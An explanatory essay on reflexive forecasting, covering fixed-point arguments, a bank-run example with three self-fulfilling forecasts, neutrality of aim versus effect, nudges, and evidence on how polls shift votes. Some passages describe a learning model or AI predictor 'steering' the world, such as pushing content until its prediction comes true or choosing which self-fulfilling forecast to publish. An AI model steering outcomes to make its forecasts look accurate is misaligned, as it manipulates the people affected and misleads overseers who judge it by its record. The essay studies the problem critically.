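# Why a forecaster whose announcements move outcomes cannot be neutral, and whether to choose among forecasts by lot

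## How a public forecast becomes a cause of what it forecasts

A reflexive forecast is one whose publication changes the event it describes. A weather forecast doesn't change whether it rains, but drivers, voters, investors and shoppers act on forecasts about themselves, and their actions help determine the figure being forecast. Economists have argued about this problem since the 1920s. The sociologist Robert Merton named its best-known variety, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948, and machine learning researchers have studied the problem as "performative prediction" since 2020. Often, several different forecasts would each come true if published, so somebody has to choose among them. This differs from the older worry that such a forecaster could never be right.

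### Morgenstern's objection

In the 1920s the Harvard Economic Service sold businessmen a forecast of the American economy for $100 a year. Its analysts plotted three curves, for speculation, business and money. They took a fall in the speculation curve as a sign that business would begin to decline six to twelve months later (Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez, 1986, *Forecasting the Depression*). The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern studied the curves during a stay at Harvard and criticized them in a book published in 1928. According to Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, Morgenstern argued that an economy was too complex for such regular patterns, and that even a good method would fail once people trusted it, because any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

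Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is doing the same, so the guessing never ends. A wheat forecast can create the same problem. If a forecaster announces a price of 100, farmers plant more because of it, and the price comes out at 80. A cleverer forecaster anticipates this and announces 80, but then farmers plant less and the price comes out at 95. Every correction provokes a reaction that calls for another correction. Morgenstern concluded that forecasting society differed in kind from forecasting nature, and that public economic forecasts could not succeed with economic theory and statistics alone.

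### The answer of 1954

The reply came a quarter of a century later, in two separate papers published in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that a forecaster can in principle find an announcement that accounts for its own effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the argument in its simplest form in *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the machine-learning work.

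Let the outcome be a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. If the forecaster announces x, the outcome is R(x), where R is called the response function. A forecast x is self-consistent if R(x) = x, meaning that it is still correct after people have heard it and reacted.

The argument can be drawn in a square, with the possible announcements along the bottom edge and the outcomes up the left edge. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point at which announcement and outcome agree. R is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at the bottom of the square, and it ends on or below the diagonal, because the diagonal ends at the top. R must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the announcement at that point comes true. In symbols, R(x) − x is at least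 zero when x is 0 and at most zero when x is 1, so if R is continuous, the intermediate value theorem shows that R(x) − x equals zero for some x from 0 to 1. For several quantities at once, the proof uses the more general Brouwer fixed-point theorem.

Suppose a radio station announces each morning how full the main road will be at eight o'clock, and drivers avoid the road when they expect a jam. If the actual percentage is 90 minus half the announced one, then an announcement of 80% produces a road 50% full, and an announcement of 20% produces a road 80% full. Both forecasts are self-defeating because drivers' reactions push the outcome away from the announced figure. But an announcement of 60% produces a road 60% full, which makes it the only exception to Morgenstern's claim.

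A forecaster who knows the response function can solve for the crossing point, 60%, and announce it once, without issuing a series of corrected forecasts. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called it a tempting mistake to suppose, as the philosopher Roger Buck had in 1963, that the theorem applies only if such a series closes in on some value. The difference matters if drivers react three times as strongly, so that (over the middle of the range) the road's percentage fullness is 150 minus one and a half times the announcement. A forecast of 70% then yields 45%, correcting to 45% yields 82.5%, and correcting to 82.5% yields about 26%. The errors grow with every revision, yet 60% would still come true if the station announced it first.

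A self-consistent forecast is stable if announcements near it move towards it as the station keeps revising them, and unstable if they move away. The forecast of 60 is stable on the ordinary road and unstable on the road with the excitable drivers. As a rule of thumb, a crossing point is stable where the response line is less steep than the diagonal, whether it slopes up or down, and unstable where it is steeper.

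### What the theorem leaves open

A forecaster could be sure that a self-consistent number exists and still never find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Each degree of belief gives a different function and so a different correct answer. Palacio-Vera also cites a model of farm prices that Kurt Rothschild published in 1964, in which the price settles through shrinking cycles if the public forecast is perfect but never settles if the forecast is slightly wrong.

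There are also objections to the mathematics. Votes come in whole numbers, so a response function for an election is never strictly continuous. This matters little if one extra vote in the forecast never shifts more than one or two real ones, because some announcement will then land within a couple of votes of the result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, raised an objection that is harder to answer. In a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data, even where the economy is otherwise well behaved. Some critics reject the whole approach. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a philosophical reply to Simon, argues that the substance of the proof is sociological and that the theorem adds nothing to it. This objection has some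 merit, because continuity is an assumption about how people react, which no theorem can establish. If people react all at once when a forecast passes some threshold, as can happen with an epidemic, the outcome can jump from above the forecast to below it, so that no single number comes true.

Grunberg (1986) wrote in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that in most cases of self-defeating public prediction, at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually", which is about as strongly as the claim should be put.

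### Several forecasts that would all come true

The pencil must meet the diagonal at least once, but the proof allows it to cross more than once.

Suppose a village dance has a hundred possible guests, most of whom will go only if they expect a crowd. The organiser announces how many people will come, and everyone believes it. Attendance depends on the announced number as follows, changing evenly between the figures given.

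| Guests announced | Guests who come |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 80 |
| 90 | 90 |

The three announcements that come true are 10, 50 and 90. If the organiser announces 60 and keeps revising the forecast to the number that would actually come, it climbs to 65, 72.5, about 81 and on towards 90. From 40 it falls to 35, 27.5, about 19 and on towards 10. So 10 and 90 are stable and 50 is unstable. All three are equally accurate, so an organiser who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer any of them. This freedom to choose among accurate forecasts is the forecaster's discretion.

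The dance is a case of a self-fulfilling forecast, one that moves the outcome towards what it announces. A bank run works the same way, with savers in place of guests. These cases differ from the road in how people react to one another. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". When a fair share of the group are hermits, as among drivers choosing a route, Palacio-Vera's model has a single stable resting point, and the forecaster's main difficulty is working out what will happen. When nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecaster whom the public fully believes can issue a correct public forecast without having a correct private one, because the public's belief in the forecast makes it come true.

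Forecasts about individuals can have the same effects when somebody with power over them acts on the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a bank whose model marks a borrower as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra burden helps cause the default. In hospitals, a forecast that a discharged patient will soon be back can prompt a follow-up visit that keeps the patient at home, whereas a forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The readmission model then looks less accurate than it was and the mortality model looks more accurate, which is a reason to be wary of judging any reflexive forecaster by its record alone.

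### Learning and steering

In machine learning, a predictor usually improves by making a forecast, measuring its error (the loss), and adjusting to fit the data. This assumes that the world producing the data doesn't change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that when the data shifts in response to a new model, the model's loss after release is the loss it would have had on today's data plus the change in loss caused by the shift. A developer can reduce the total by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means changing the world so that the model's forecasts are accurate. For example, a video site can learn that a visitor likes cooking programmes, or it can put cooking programmes at the top of the page until the visitor watches them and then count the prediction as a success.

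A forecaster can have a strong incentive to steer events. Suppose an event's chance of happening always equals the chance the forecaster announces. An announcement of 50% is then perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the times the forecaster announces 50%. It is also as uninformative as a forecast can be, with an average squared error of 0.25, the largest possible in this setting. An announcement of 0% or 100% is calibrated too, and has no error. A forecaster who wants a low error will therefore push the event to one extreme or the other, with zero error either way.

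Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved both halves of this in general. Forecasters can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when the response function is discontinuous and they do not know it beforehand. They do this by learning from many similar cases and drawing each announcement at random from a suitable distribution. The error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases. (The random draw is for accuracy, not fairness.) But Perdomo also showed that forecasts with this guarantee can have the highest loss of any available. The result partly answers the objection that nobody knows the response function, at least for a hospital that sees thousands of patients. It helps less with a single election or panic, where there are not many similar cases to learn from.

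Papers in this field call a model "performatively stable" if no rival would do better on the data that the model brings about. This property resembles self-consistency, and does not imply that revised forecasts would lead back to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber. An organiser who announces 10 guests every year, and counts 10 every year, will never see evidence that 90 would have come under a different announcement.

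### Moore's law and forecasts of AI

The best-known industrial example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how it went from a description of a trend to a shared plan. The American semiconductor industry's association used it as the baseline of its technology roadmaps, and firms, investors and governments timed their spending by it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind its competitors if it did not keep pace with the curve. Chip makers were trackers, in Palacio-Vera's sense. We cannot know now whether a slower curve, announced with the same authority, would have held just as well, but Moore's explanation allows for it.

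Sarma and colleagues think that forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, also influence what they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up the work, while pessimistic ones may slow it. But optimistic forecasts also make regulation seem more urgent, and regulation could slow the work, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues do not estimate the size of these effects. They add that a shared timetable can help governments and companies coordinate safety research and investment. They conclude that such forecasts "are not neutral observations of an external reality".

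### Two meanings of neutrality

Whether that is a serious charge depends on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers have debated the word for decades, mostly by asking whether a state can be neutral among its citizens' ideas of a good life. Alan Montefiore, in *Neutrality and Impartiality* (1975), described a neutral party to a conflict as one that tries to help or hinder all sides to the same degree. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), examined a stricter principle, under which a government may not make one way of life more likely to win out than another unless it also cancels the effect. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), distinguished neutrality of effect from neutrality of aim, gave up the first as impracticable, and kept a version of the second.

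Applied to forecasting, neutrality of effect means that the forecaster's act leaves every possible outcome as likely as it would have been without it, or helps and hinders all sides equally. Neutrality of aim means that the forecaster does not choose an act because of the outcome or side it favours, whatever its effects.

The argument from reflexive forecasts counts against neutrality of effect. If the road would have been 75% full without the broadcast, a station that announces 60% changes what many drivers do, and it could not have announced a correct figure without doing so. The station is still neutral in aim, because it chose 60% as the only figure that would come true and would have announced any other figure for the same reason. For the organiser of the dance, three different forecasts would each come true if announced, so the choice among them has to depend on something other than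 accuracy. If it depends on a preference for full halls, the organiser is not neutral in aim either.

Keeping quiet is not clearly neutral either, even though it leads to the no-announcement baseline, which is what would happen if the forecaster said nothing. Raz raised a difficulty about baselines that applies here. A country has been selling food to one of two states that go to war with each other. If it keeps selling, it feeds one army, and if it stops, it harms that army compared with the day before, so it is unclear which course counts as doing nothing. A forecaster with regular subscribers has the same problem, because they will read something into a missing or vague forecast. Fair and colleagues retell a story about the Harvard Economic Service in the summer of 1929. A statistical assistant saw signs of a sharp downturn in the charts, and W. L. Crum, a professor there, kept the finding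 out of the published report, partly because he saw no cause for a downturn in current business and partly because he feared that a gloomy forecast from so influential a service would itself do damage. The data only mildly support the story, since the service had warned of a recession that April and May and had softened its tone by September. Whether or not it is true, the story shows how a forecaster could make a decision about other people's savings by leaving a sentence out of a report.

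When several forecasts would each come true if announced, can a forecaster choose among them, or stay silent, and still be neutral? If accuracy cannot settle the choice, is drawing lots among those forecasts a fairer and more legitimate default than leaving it to the forecaster's judgement?

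## A bank-run forecast with three correct answers

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so it can fail if too many of them want it back at once. A depositor who expects a run therefore has good reason to join it, even if the bank's loans are sound. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a small numerical example. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction when they decide whether to withdraw. This is like the village dance, except that the forecast is now a probability instead of a head count, which makes it much harder to check afterwards.

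### The three answers

Let p be the chance of a run that the newspaper announces. Once readers have reacted, the actual chance is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Here f is the response function, written R in the general argument. The formula subtracts a correction from the announced figure, so an announcement comes true exactly when the correction is zero. That happens only when one of the three bracketed factors is zero, at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are therefore self-consistent, and no others are.

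If the newspaper announces 30%, the brackets are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6, and their product is 0.036. The formula subtracts 1.5 times that, or 5.4 points, so the actual chance of a run is 24.6%. If the newspaper announces 70%, the product is −0.012, so the formula adds 1.8 points and the actual chance is 71.8%.

The slope of f at a self-consistent forecast determines whether that forecast is stable. At each of the three forecasts, one bracket is zero, so the slope is 1 minus 1.5 times the product of the other two brackets.

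| Self-consistent forecast | Product of the other two brackets | Slope of f | What one revision does to a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.4 | shrinks it to 40% of its size |
| 60% | −0.15 | 1.225 | enlarges it by 22.5% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.64 | shrinks it to 64% of its size |

The line is steeper than the diagonal only at 60%. Suppose the newspaper recalculates every morning, as long as the bank is still open, and publishes the chance that its previous announcement produced. The forecast then drifts away from 60%, upward if it began above 60% and downward if it began below.

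| Revisions made | Forecast that starts at 50% | Forecast that starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 78.1% |
| 6 | 26.3% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |

The left-hand column is heading to 10% and the right-hand column to 90%. Even a newspaper that starts at 59% ends up near 10%, and one that starts at 61% ends up near 90%. An announcement of exactly 60% would still come true, like the forecast for the excitable drivers, but a newspaper that missed 60% by any amount and kept revising would never get back to it.

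Oesterheld and colleagues see some merit in procedures that repeatedly fit the forecast to the latest result. The starting point determines which answer such a procedure reaches, so the predictor does not select an answer to serve a goal, and they suggest that an AI built this way could be safer. But somebody has to supply the starting point. An editor who knows about the threshold at 60% and starts the process at 55% or 65% has chosen whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

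### The argument against neutrality

The newspaper's position can stand for that of any forecaster whose announcements move outcomes:

1. The forecaster must do something: publish one figure or another, say something vague, or say nothing.
2. Some probability distribution over outcomes follows each of these acts. For the bank, this is just the chance of a run.
3. The distributions are not all the same.
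4. The forecaster knows, at least roughly, which distribution follows which act.
5. So a forecaster who picks an act knowingly picks a distribution of outcomes.

The example bears first on neutrality of effect, whatever the newspaper's motives. Suppose the chance of a run would be 20% if the newspaper announced nothing. A forecast that was neutral in effect would leave it at 20%, but the three correct forecasts change it to 10%, 60% or 90%. The newspaper could keep the chance at 20% by announcing about 25%, but that forecast would be false. Whatever the response function, a correct public forecast leaves the chance unchanged only if the chance without an announcement is itself one of the self-consistent forecasts.

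Silence would also keep the chance of a run at 20%. The editors would know that an announcement could have made it 10%, though some people will object that a silent forecaster has merely failed to act. If the newspaper normally prints a figure, readers may take its absence as bad news, and then the chance wouldn't stay at 20%.

The argument applies only if the forecast influences depositors. If readers ignore the newspaper, the chance of a run is 20% whatever it prints, so there is only one correct forecast for the editors to print. Creating three correct forecasts also takes much more influence than making different announcements lead to different outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is exactly one self-consistent forecast if changing the announcement always moves the outcome by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. In the bank example, raising the announcement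 from 10% to 90% raises the actual chance by the same 80 points. Few newspapers are likely to have that much influence over depositors. A central bank or a deposit insurer might, because depositors know that everyone else is listening too. The response function in the example was not estimated from a real bank, so it shows only that three correct answers are possible, not how often forecasters face them.

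The argument also requires the forecaster to know something about how depositors will respond. A forecaster who has no idea still affects them, but doesn't knowingly choose an outcome. The argument probably fails most often for this reason, given how much Palacio-Vera's forecaster would need to know about public belief. But it fails less often than it would if the forecaster needed to know the full response function, because editors who know only that a figure of 90% would frighten people and 10% would calm them already know enough to be choosing an outcome.

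Finally, there must be several forecasts that would each come true if announced. Otherwise, the forecaster has a good answer to any complaint. The radio station changed the traffic by announcing 60%, but it could tell an angry driver that no other figure would have been true. The newspaper can't say this to a depositor who lost money after it announced 90%. But the depositor may never learn that another forecast would also have been correct. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the expert knows the response function and the person who asks for the forecast does not. Someone who doesn't know the response function sees only that the announced forecast came true.

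### Why a good record proves little

Before publication, the editors can't use accuracy to choose among 10%, 60% and 90%, just as the organiser of the dance couldn't use it to choose a forecast. (The usual scoring rules give higher scores to confident forecasts, and so favour 10% or 90% over 60%, but that incentive doesn't help the editors decide which figure to print.) Oesterheld and colleagues treat self-consistency as their standard of honesty, arguing that nobody can base a decision on a figure far from what then happens. But they also write that a very capable predictor should ideally not think about influencing the world at all, or failing that, should choose good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones. "Good" here has to mean good for somebody, and nobody can judge that from the forecast's accuracy.

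Editors who announced 90% can't justify that choice by pointing to the bank's failure. A forecast of 10% would have been just as correct if they had announced it, and the bank would probably still be open. A longer record doesn't help, because about ninety of a hundred such banks will fail if a newspaper announces 90% for each, and about ten will fail if it announces 10%. The forecasts will match the failure rate in either case.

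Even wrong announcements are hard to detect here. The largest error, from announcing 0%, is only 8.1 points. If a newspaper announces a 50% chance of a run, the actual chance becomes 47.6%. It would take roughly 1,700 comparable banks, all with that announcement, for this gap to reach two standard errors, a common rough test for telling a real difference from luck. A single bank either has a run or does not, and either outcome is compatible with almost any forecast.

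King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, explain why people rarely notice such cases. They imagine police captains who each receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. Unknown to anyone, a software bug has made the predictions random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted areas. The extra officers record more crime there, and after a month the predictions seem accurate. A second captain changes which officers go to the predicted areas but not how many, sees that the predictions don't match the crime figures, and starts asking questions. A third, who wants to spare officers stress, keeps them away from the predicted areas and also finds the predictions wrong. Only the first captain got no warning that the predictions were worthless, because that captain's own orders had made them come true. King and Mertens call this "errors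 without error signals".

Extra patrols may change only how much crime the police record, not how much occurs, whereas a bank run is a real event that empties the bank. The bank forecast is just as hard to check, and perhaps harder. King and Mertens point out that when people don't understand a system well, comparing predictions with results may be the best check they have, and a self-fulfilling prediction passes it. A better check would be to withhold the forecast in some places and compare what happens there with what happens elsewhere. A police department with many districts could do that, but a newspaper writing about one bank has no comparable bank to use as a control.

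They also describe how each success makes people readier to believe a source's next prediction, even if they first trusted it for poor reasons, such as its reputation or mere availability. This bears on the doubt about whether any newspaper has enough influence to create three correct answers. A forecaster that starts with a modest following and a few successes may acquire that influence later, and its readers will think they are rewarding insight.

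The effect of a self-fulfilling forecast is also hard to identify in any particular case. King and Mertens separate predictions that changed the outcome from those that brought about an outcome that would have happened anyway by another route. If the baseline is 20% and the newspaper announces 90% for a hundred similar banks, about ninety fail, and at least seventy of those would have survived without the announcement, but nobody could tell which ones. Depositors at any of the ninety could blame the newspaper, which could reply that their bank might have failed anyway.

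Their account seems too reassuring on one point. They argue that a group in which everyone understands what is going on cannot deliberately make a prediction fulfil itself, because the statement is then a step towards shaping what happens and no longer a prediction. That may be right about the word "prediction", but a bank run doesn't depend on confused depositors. Someone who knows that the 90% forecast is true only because the newspaper printed it still has good reason to withdraw, since the others have read it too. Telling readers how the forecast works would usefully make the editors easier to hold to account, but it needn't weaken the forecast's effect.

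Warnings can have the opposite effect and prevent what they predict, which is known as the prophet's paradox. A teacher tells a student to expect a fail, the student studies harder and passes, and the teacher looks like a poor judge. Similarly, suppose an investor with Warren Buffett's following says that private equity, the business of buying stakes in companies that don't trade on a stock exchange, is overpriced and will do badly. Followers take their money out, and for a while the falling prices seem to confirm the warning. But private equity managers with less money to spend buy only the companies they rank highest, so their returns on those purchases rise. The forecast may have been right about the market as it stood, but the later returns contradict it, and some of the investor's clients will leave.

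This is an argument, not an established finding, because many other things move investment returns and their effects are hard to separate. Traders who saw the pattern often enough would presumably learn to allow for it, but bank runs are too rare for people to learn this way. If a regulator reads the newspaper's 90% forecast, lends the bank cash and prevents the run, the forecast looks like a false alarm, whereas if depositors read it and panic, it turns out right. So a forecaster can earn a better record by causing a disaster than by preventing one. Similarly, the hospital models look better when a patient dies and worse when a follow-up visit keeps a patient at home.

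One remedy is to test forecasters with sealed predictions, which nobody reads until the event is over. This would show how well a forecaster understands a bank when no forecast is announced, but not which of the three figures the forecaster ought to publish, because a sealed figure can't affect what depositors do.

### What the argument over nudges adds

Designers of menus, forms and pension schemes have been arguing about a similar problem since Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein published *Nudge* in 2008. A nudge is a design detail that predictably steers people without removing any option or changing its cost much. In their best-known example, Carolyn runs a school cafeteria and knows that pupils take more of whatever catches their eye. She has to put the food somewhere, and every layout, even a random one, influences what pupils eat. Thaler and Sunstein concluded that she might as well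 arrange it to make the pupils better off.

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, agree that the influence is inevitable but point out that this is nearly trivial. Carolyn can't avoid influencing the pupils, but she could arrange the food for profit rather than for their own good. Likewise, the newspaper must affect depositors, but it doesn't follow that it should try to save the bank or do anything else in particular.

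The philosophers Hausman and Welch made the best-known reply to Thaler and Sunstein in 2010, and Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, reproduces its main passages. They accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it. But they insist that deliberate shaping is different, even if people would have chosen just as badly without it, because "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". Applied to a forecaster, this argument defends neutrality of aim, since the newspaper can avoid trying to influence the run even though it can't avoid affecting it.

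Part of Hausman and Welch's complaint against nudges doesn't apply here. They worry most about influence that bypasses people's reasoning, such as a government flashing "Brush your teeth!" on television screens too briefly for viewers to notice. A depositor who withdraws on reading "90%" is reasoning well from a true statement, which is closer to the rational persuasion they approve of. But the newspaper hasn't told depositors that it could have printed 10% just as truthfully, which they would want to know. Schmidt, in *The Power to Nudge*, describes a related fear about governments, which is that citizens can't easily control inconspicuous influence and that those who hold it have "alien control" over them. A newspaper that quietly picks one of three true figures has some of that power, and it would have less if it published its rule for choosing.

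Ivanković and Moles offer the most direct challenge to Hausman and Welch. They argue that controlling other people's behaviour requires knowing how one's acts will affect it. Naïve Bill, a beginner, has learnt the effect of just one cafeteria layout. If he uses it, customers can fairly complain, because he could have chosen not to. Carolyn knows what every layout will do, including the existing one and a random one, so she can't escape control by leaving things as they are. Carolyn then loses her job, and staff who don't know the effects of any layout happen to put the food back almost exactly as she had it. Her successor, James, knows what the layout does and leaves it in place. Ivanković and Moles think a customer has exactly as much ground to complain about James as about Carolyn, and this seems right. An editor who knows the response function and stays silent is in James's position.

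Pedersen goes further than Ivanković and Moles. *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* argues that because designers will contribute to people's choices anyway, they may consider what those choices are. On that view, the newspaper needn't pretend to be indifferent between a run and no run.

The radio station can still be fully neutral in its aim, because only one figure would come true. Hausman and Welch's distinction between influencing people and trying to steer them fits this case well.

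The newspaper can be neutral in aim only if its editors have some way of choosing among 10%, 60% and 90% that doesn't depend on which outcome they want. They could revise from the last published figure until it stops moving, publish whichever correct forecast lies nearest the no-announcement baseline, or toss a coin between 10% and 90%. An editor who honestly follows such a rule is neutral in aim while following it. But an editor can also pick the forecast by picking the rule. If the last published figure was 55%, an editor who knows about the threshold and adopts the rule of revising from that figure has picked 10%. To be neutral in aim, the editors must therefore also adopt the rule before they know which side it will help, or for reasons they would stand by if it helped the other side.

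Even then, the defence covers only the editors' motives. A depositor who lost money after the newspaper announced 90% may accept that nobody there wanted the bank to fail, and still ask why it didn't print 10%. The editors knew what effect each figure would have, so they need a reason for the one they chose, or for the rule that produced it.

If the bank is sound, a run harms almost everyone involved, except a few speculators who have bet against it. An editor who prints 10% because it will probably keep the bank open isn't neutral in aim, but hardly anyone would object. This justification depends on depositors, staff and borrowers wanting the same thing. Voters in an election want different outcomes, so a pollster who picked among several self-fulfilling forecasts for the good of the country would be taking a side.

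## Election forecasts and bans on publishing polls

Many governments have banned publishing polls until voting ends because polls influence voters. Whether a ban makes anyone neutral depends on how much polls change votes and on what voters conclude when no poll appears.

Herbert Simon's 1954 paper, one of the two that showed how a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction, described two ways voters might react to a poll. In a bandwagon effect, people become more likely to vote for a candidate they expect to win, and in an underdog effect they become less likely to. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% adds a fifth of a point to the result. The forecast that comes true is then 52.5%. If each point subtracts a fifth of a point instead, it is about 51.7%. Only one forecast can come true in each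 case. More than one could come true only if, over some range, raising the forecast by a point raised the result by more than a point.

Forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning need less influence than this, because a small shift in votes can greatly change the odds of a close race. Suppose two candidates are level, the result has a standard deviation of two points, and a candidate gets six points more when everyone thinks they are certain to win than when everyone thinks they are certain to lose. Announcing that one candidate has an 86% chance of winning then raises that candidate's expected share to about 52.2%, which gives them an 86% chance of winning, so the forecast is correct. Announcements of 14% and 50% would be correct too. These numbers are invented, and six points would be a large effect for a forecast.

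### Do polls change how people vote?

In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, Farjam (2021) had participants vote on how to divide $1,200 among politically active groups. When they could see polls, votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average, at the expense of both middling and minor options. The effect was similar across voting systems and political issues. *How election polls shape voting behaviour* (Dahlgaard et al.) reports a survey experiment in which a large national sample of Danes saw news stories about a party rising or falling in the polls. Intentions to vote for the party rose or fell accordingly, with a stronger effect when the party was rising.

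Both experiments showed people a poll and asked for a decision soon afterwards. The evidence is weaker for real campaigns, where voters have months of other news to go on. Unkelbach, John and Vogel (2022), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, matched interviews from the 55 days before Germany's 2021 election with the polls published at the time. They found no bandwagon effect, except that people interviewed the day after good polls for the Social Democrats were more inclined to vote for the party. This exception is hard to interpret, because whatever improved the party's polls may also have won over the people interviewed the next day.

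In *The Power of Polls?*, Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021) ran ten experiments with simulated campaigns in six countries, from Argentina to New Zealand, and randomly chose which participants could see polls. Random assignment separates the effect of a poll from the effect of the events behind it, and repeating the experiment in several countries guards against mistaking one country's habits for a general rule. But a simulated campaign can't reproduce years of loyalty to a party.

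The two effects can also cancel out, leaving the totals unchanged, if as many people desert the leader out of sympathy for the loser as join the leader because others have. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) followed 1,007 Polish voters from a month before the 2019 parliamentary election until after it. Those who knew least about politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, while those who cared most about equal shares were more likely to switch to a trailing one. Two further experiments with simulated elections supported both findings. So a forecast can change many votes without changing the result, but a pollster can't count on the two groups being the same size.

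### Do forecasts keep people at home?

A forecast can also change who votes. In the standard model, a person votes if P × B + D is greater than C, where P is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B the benefit of a win, D the sense of duty and C the time, effort and expense of voting. A forecast that makes the result look settled lowers P.

In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested whether forecasts of the chance of winning do this more than forecasts of vote share. They first showed 4,151 Americans an imaginary Senate race. Participants told that their candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. Participants given the same forecast as an 87% chance of winning expected the candidate to get 64.6%, a landslide. Some confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Forecasts of the chance of winning look decisive even to people who understand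 them, because a candidate forecast to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, has an 84% chance of winning.

About 93% of participants said they would vote whichever forecast they saw, but saying this is easier than voting. Westwood and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 1,171 people played five rounds of an election game for money. Each player started with $15, could pay $1 to vote for a team, and gained $2 if the team won or lost $2 if it lost. The forecasts shown to players were random. Voting fell by 3.4 points when the announced chance of winning was 20 points from even, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points from even. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect, but the announced shares were always within ten points of even, which left little variation from which to measure one.

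The claim that such forecasts could have cost Hillary Clinton votes in 2016 drew criticism. Statisticians largely accepted that a stated chance of winning makes people expect too wide a margin, but the effect on turnout was disputed. Surveys of voting intentions, including the first of these two studies, had found no clear effect, and many things besides a forecast bring people to the polls. People also misread forecasts least when a race is close, which is when a few abstentions matter most. But Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by 0.7, so even a small drop in turnout on her side alone could have cost her those states. The game can't show whether this happened, because it had no parties, neighbours or campaign workers, and its players had very little besides the forecast to go on.

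Westwood and colleagues also describe a case in which people had information besides the forecast. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Their odds on a betting market rose above 50%, and yields on American government bonds rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Traders with money at stake seem to have followed the mistaken forecast, although some may have misread the same counts themselves.

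### People who voted after hearing the result

Before 2005, French citizens in the Caribbean, French Guiana and Polynesia could still vote in presidential elections after television had announced the result from mainland France. About 96% of the population lived on the mainland, so the race was nearly always over. A reform then moved their voting to Saturday, a day before the mainland voted. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, used the change as a natural experiment. Between the elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in these western territories, and from 55% to 64% in the eastern territories, which had always voted before the mainland result. From the difference, they estimate that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 points. Their other estimates, using elections from 1981 to 2012, range from 6 to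 18 points. They found no significant change in parliamentary elections, where the mainland result doesn't decide who represents a territory, so a general revival of interest in voting probably doesn't explain the rise.

They also report that the western territories were more inclined to back the mainland's winner when they could hear the result before voting. The evidence for this is much weaker. It compares five territories over twelve rounds of voting, only four of them held after the reform, and doesn't show whether people changed their minds or the losers' supporters stayed at home.

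Brazil's 2018 presidential election seems to separate the two. Officials released no results until 7 p.m. in Brasília, when voting closed in the country's westernmost time zone. New fingerprint readers failed so often that some people were still queuing then, and they voted when they could already see on their phones that Jair Bolsonaro was far ahead. About 8,500 of the country's 454,000 voting machines were still in use. On those machines, after adjustment for other differences, Bolsonaro's share was 5.7 points higher than elsewhere, and his main rival Fernando Haddad's was 7.4 points lower. In the run-off, about a thousand machines stayed open late, and the differences grew to 11.8 and 12.1 points. Blank and spoiled votes barely changed, which suggests that people switched sides. Since only two candidates were left, they can't have been switching to avoid wasting a vote on a third.

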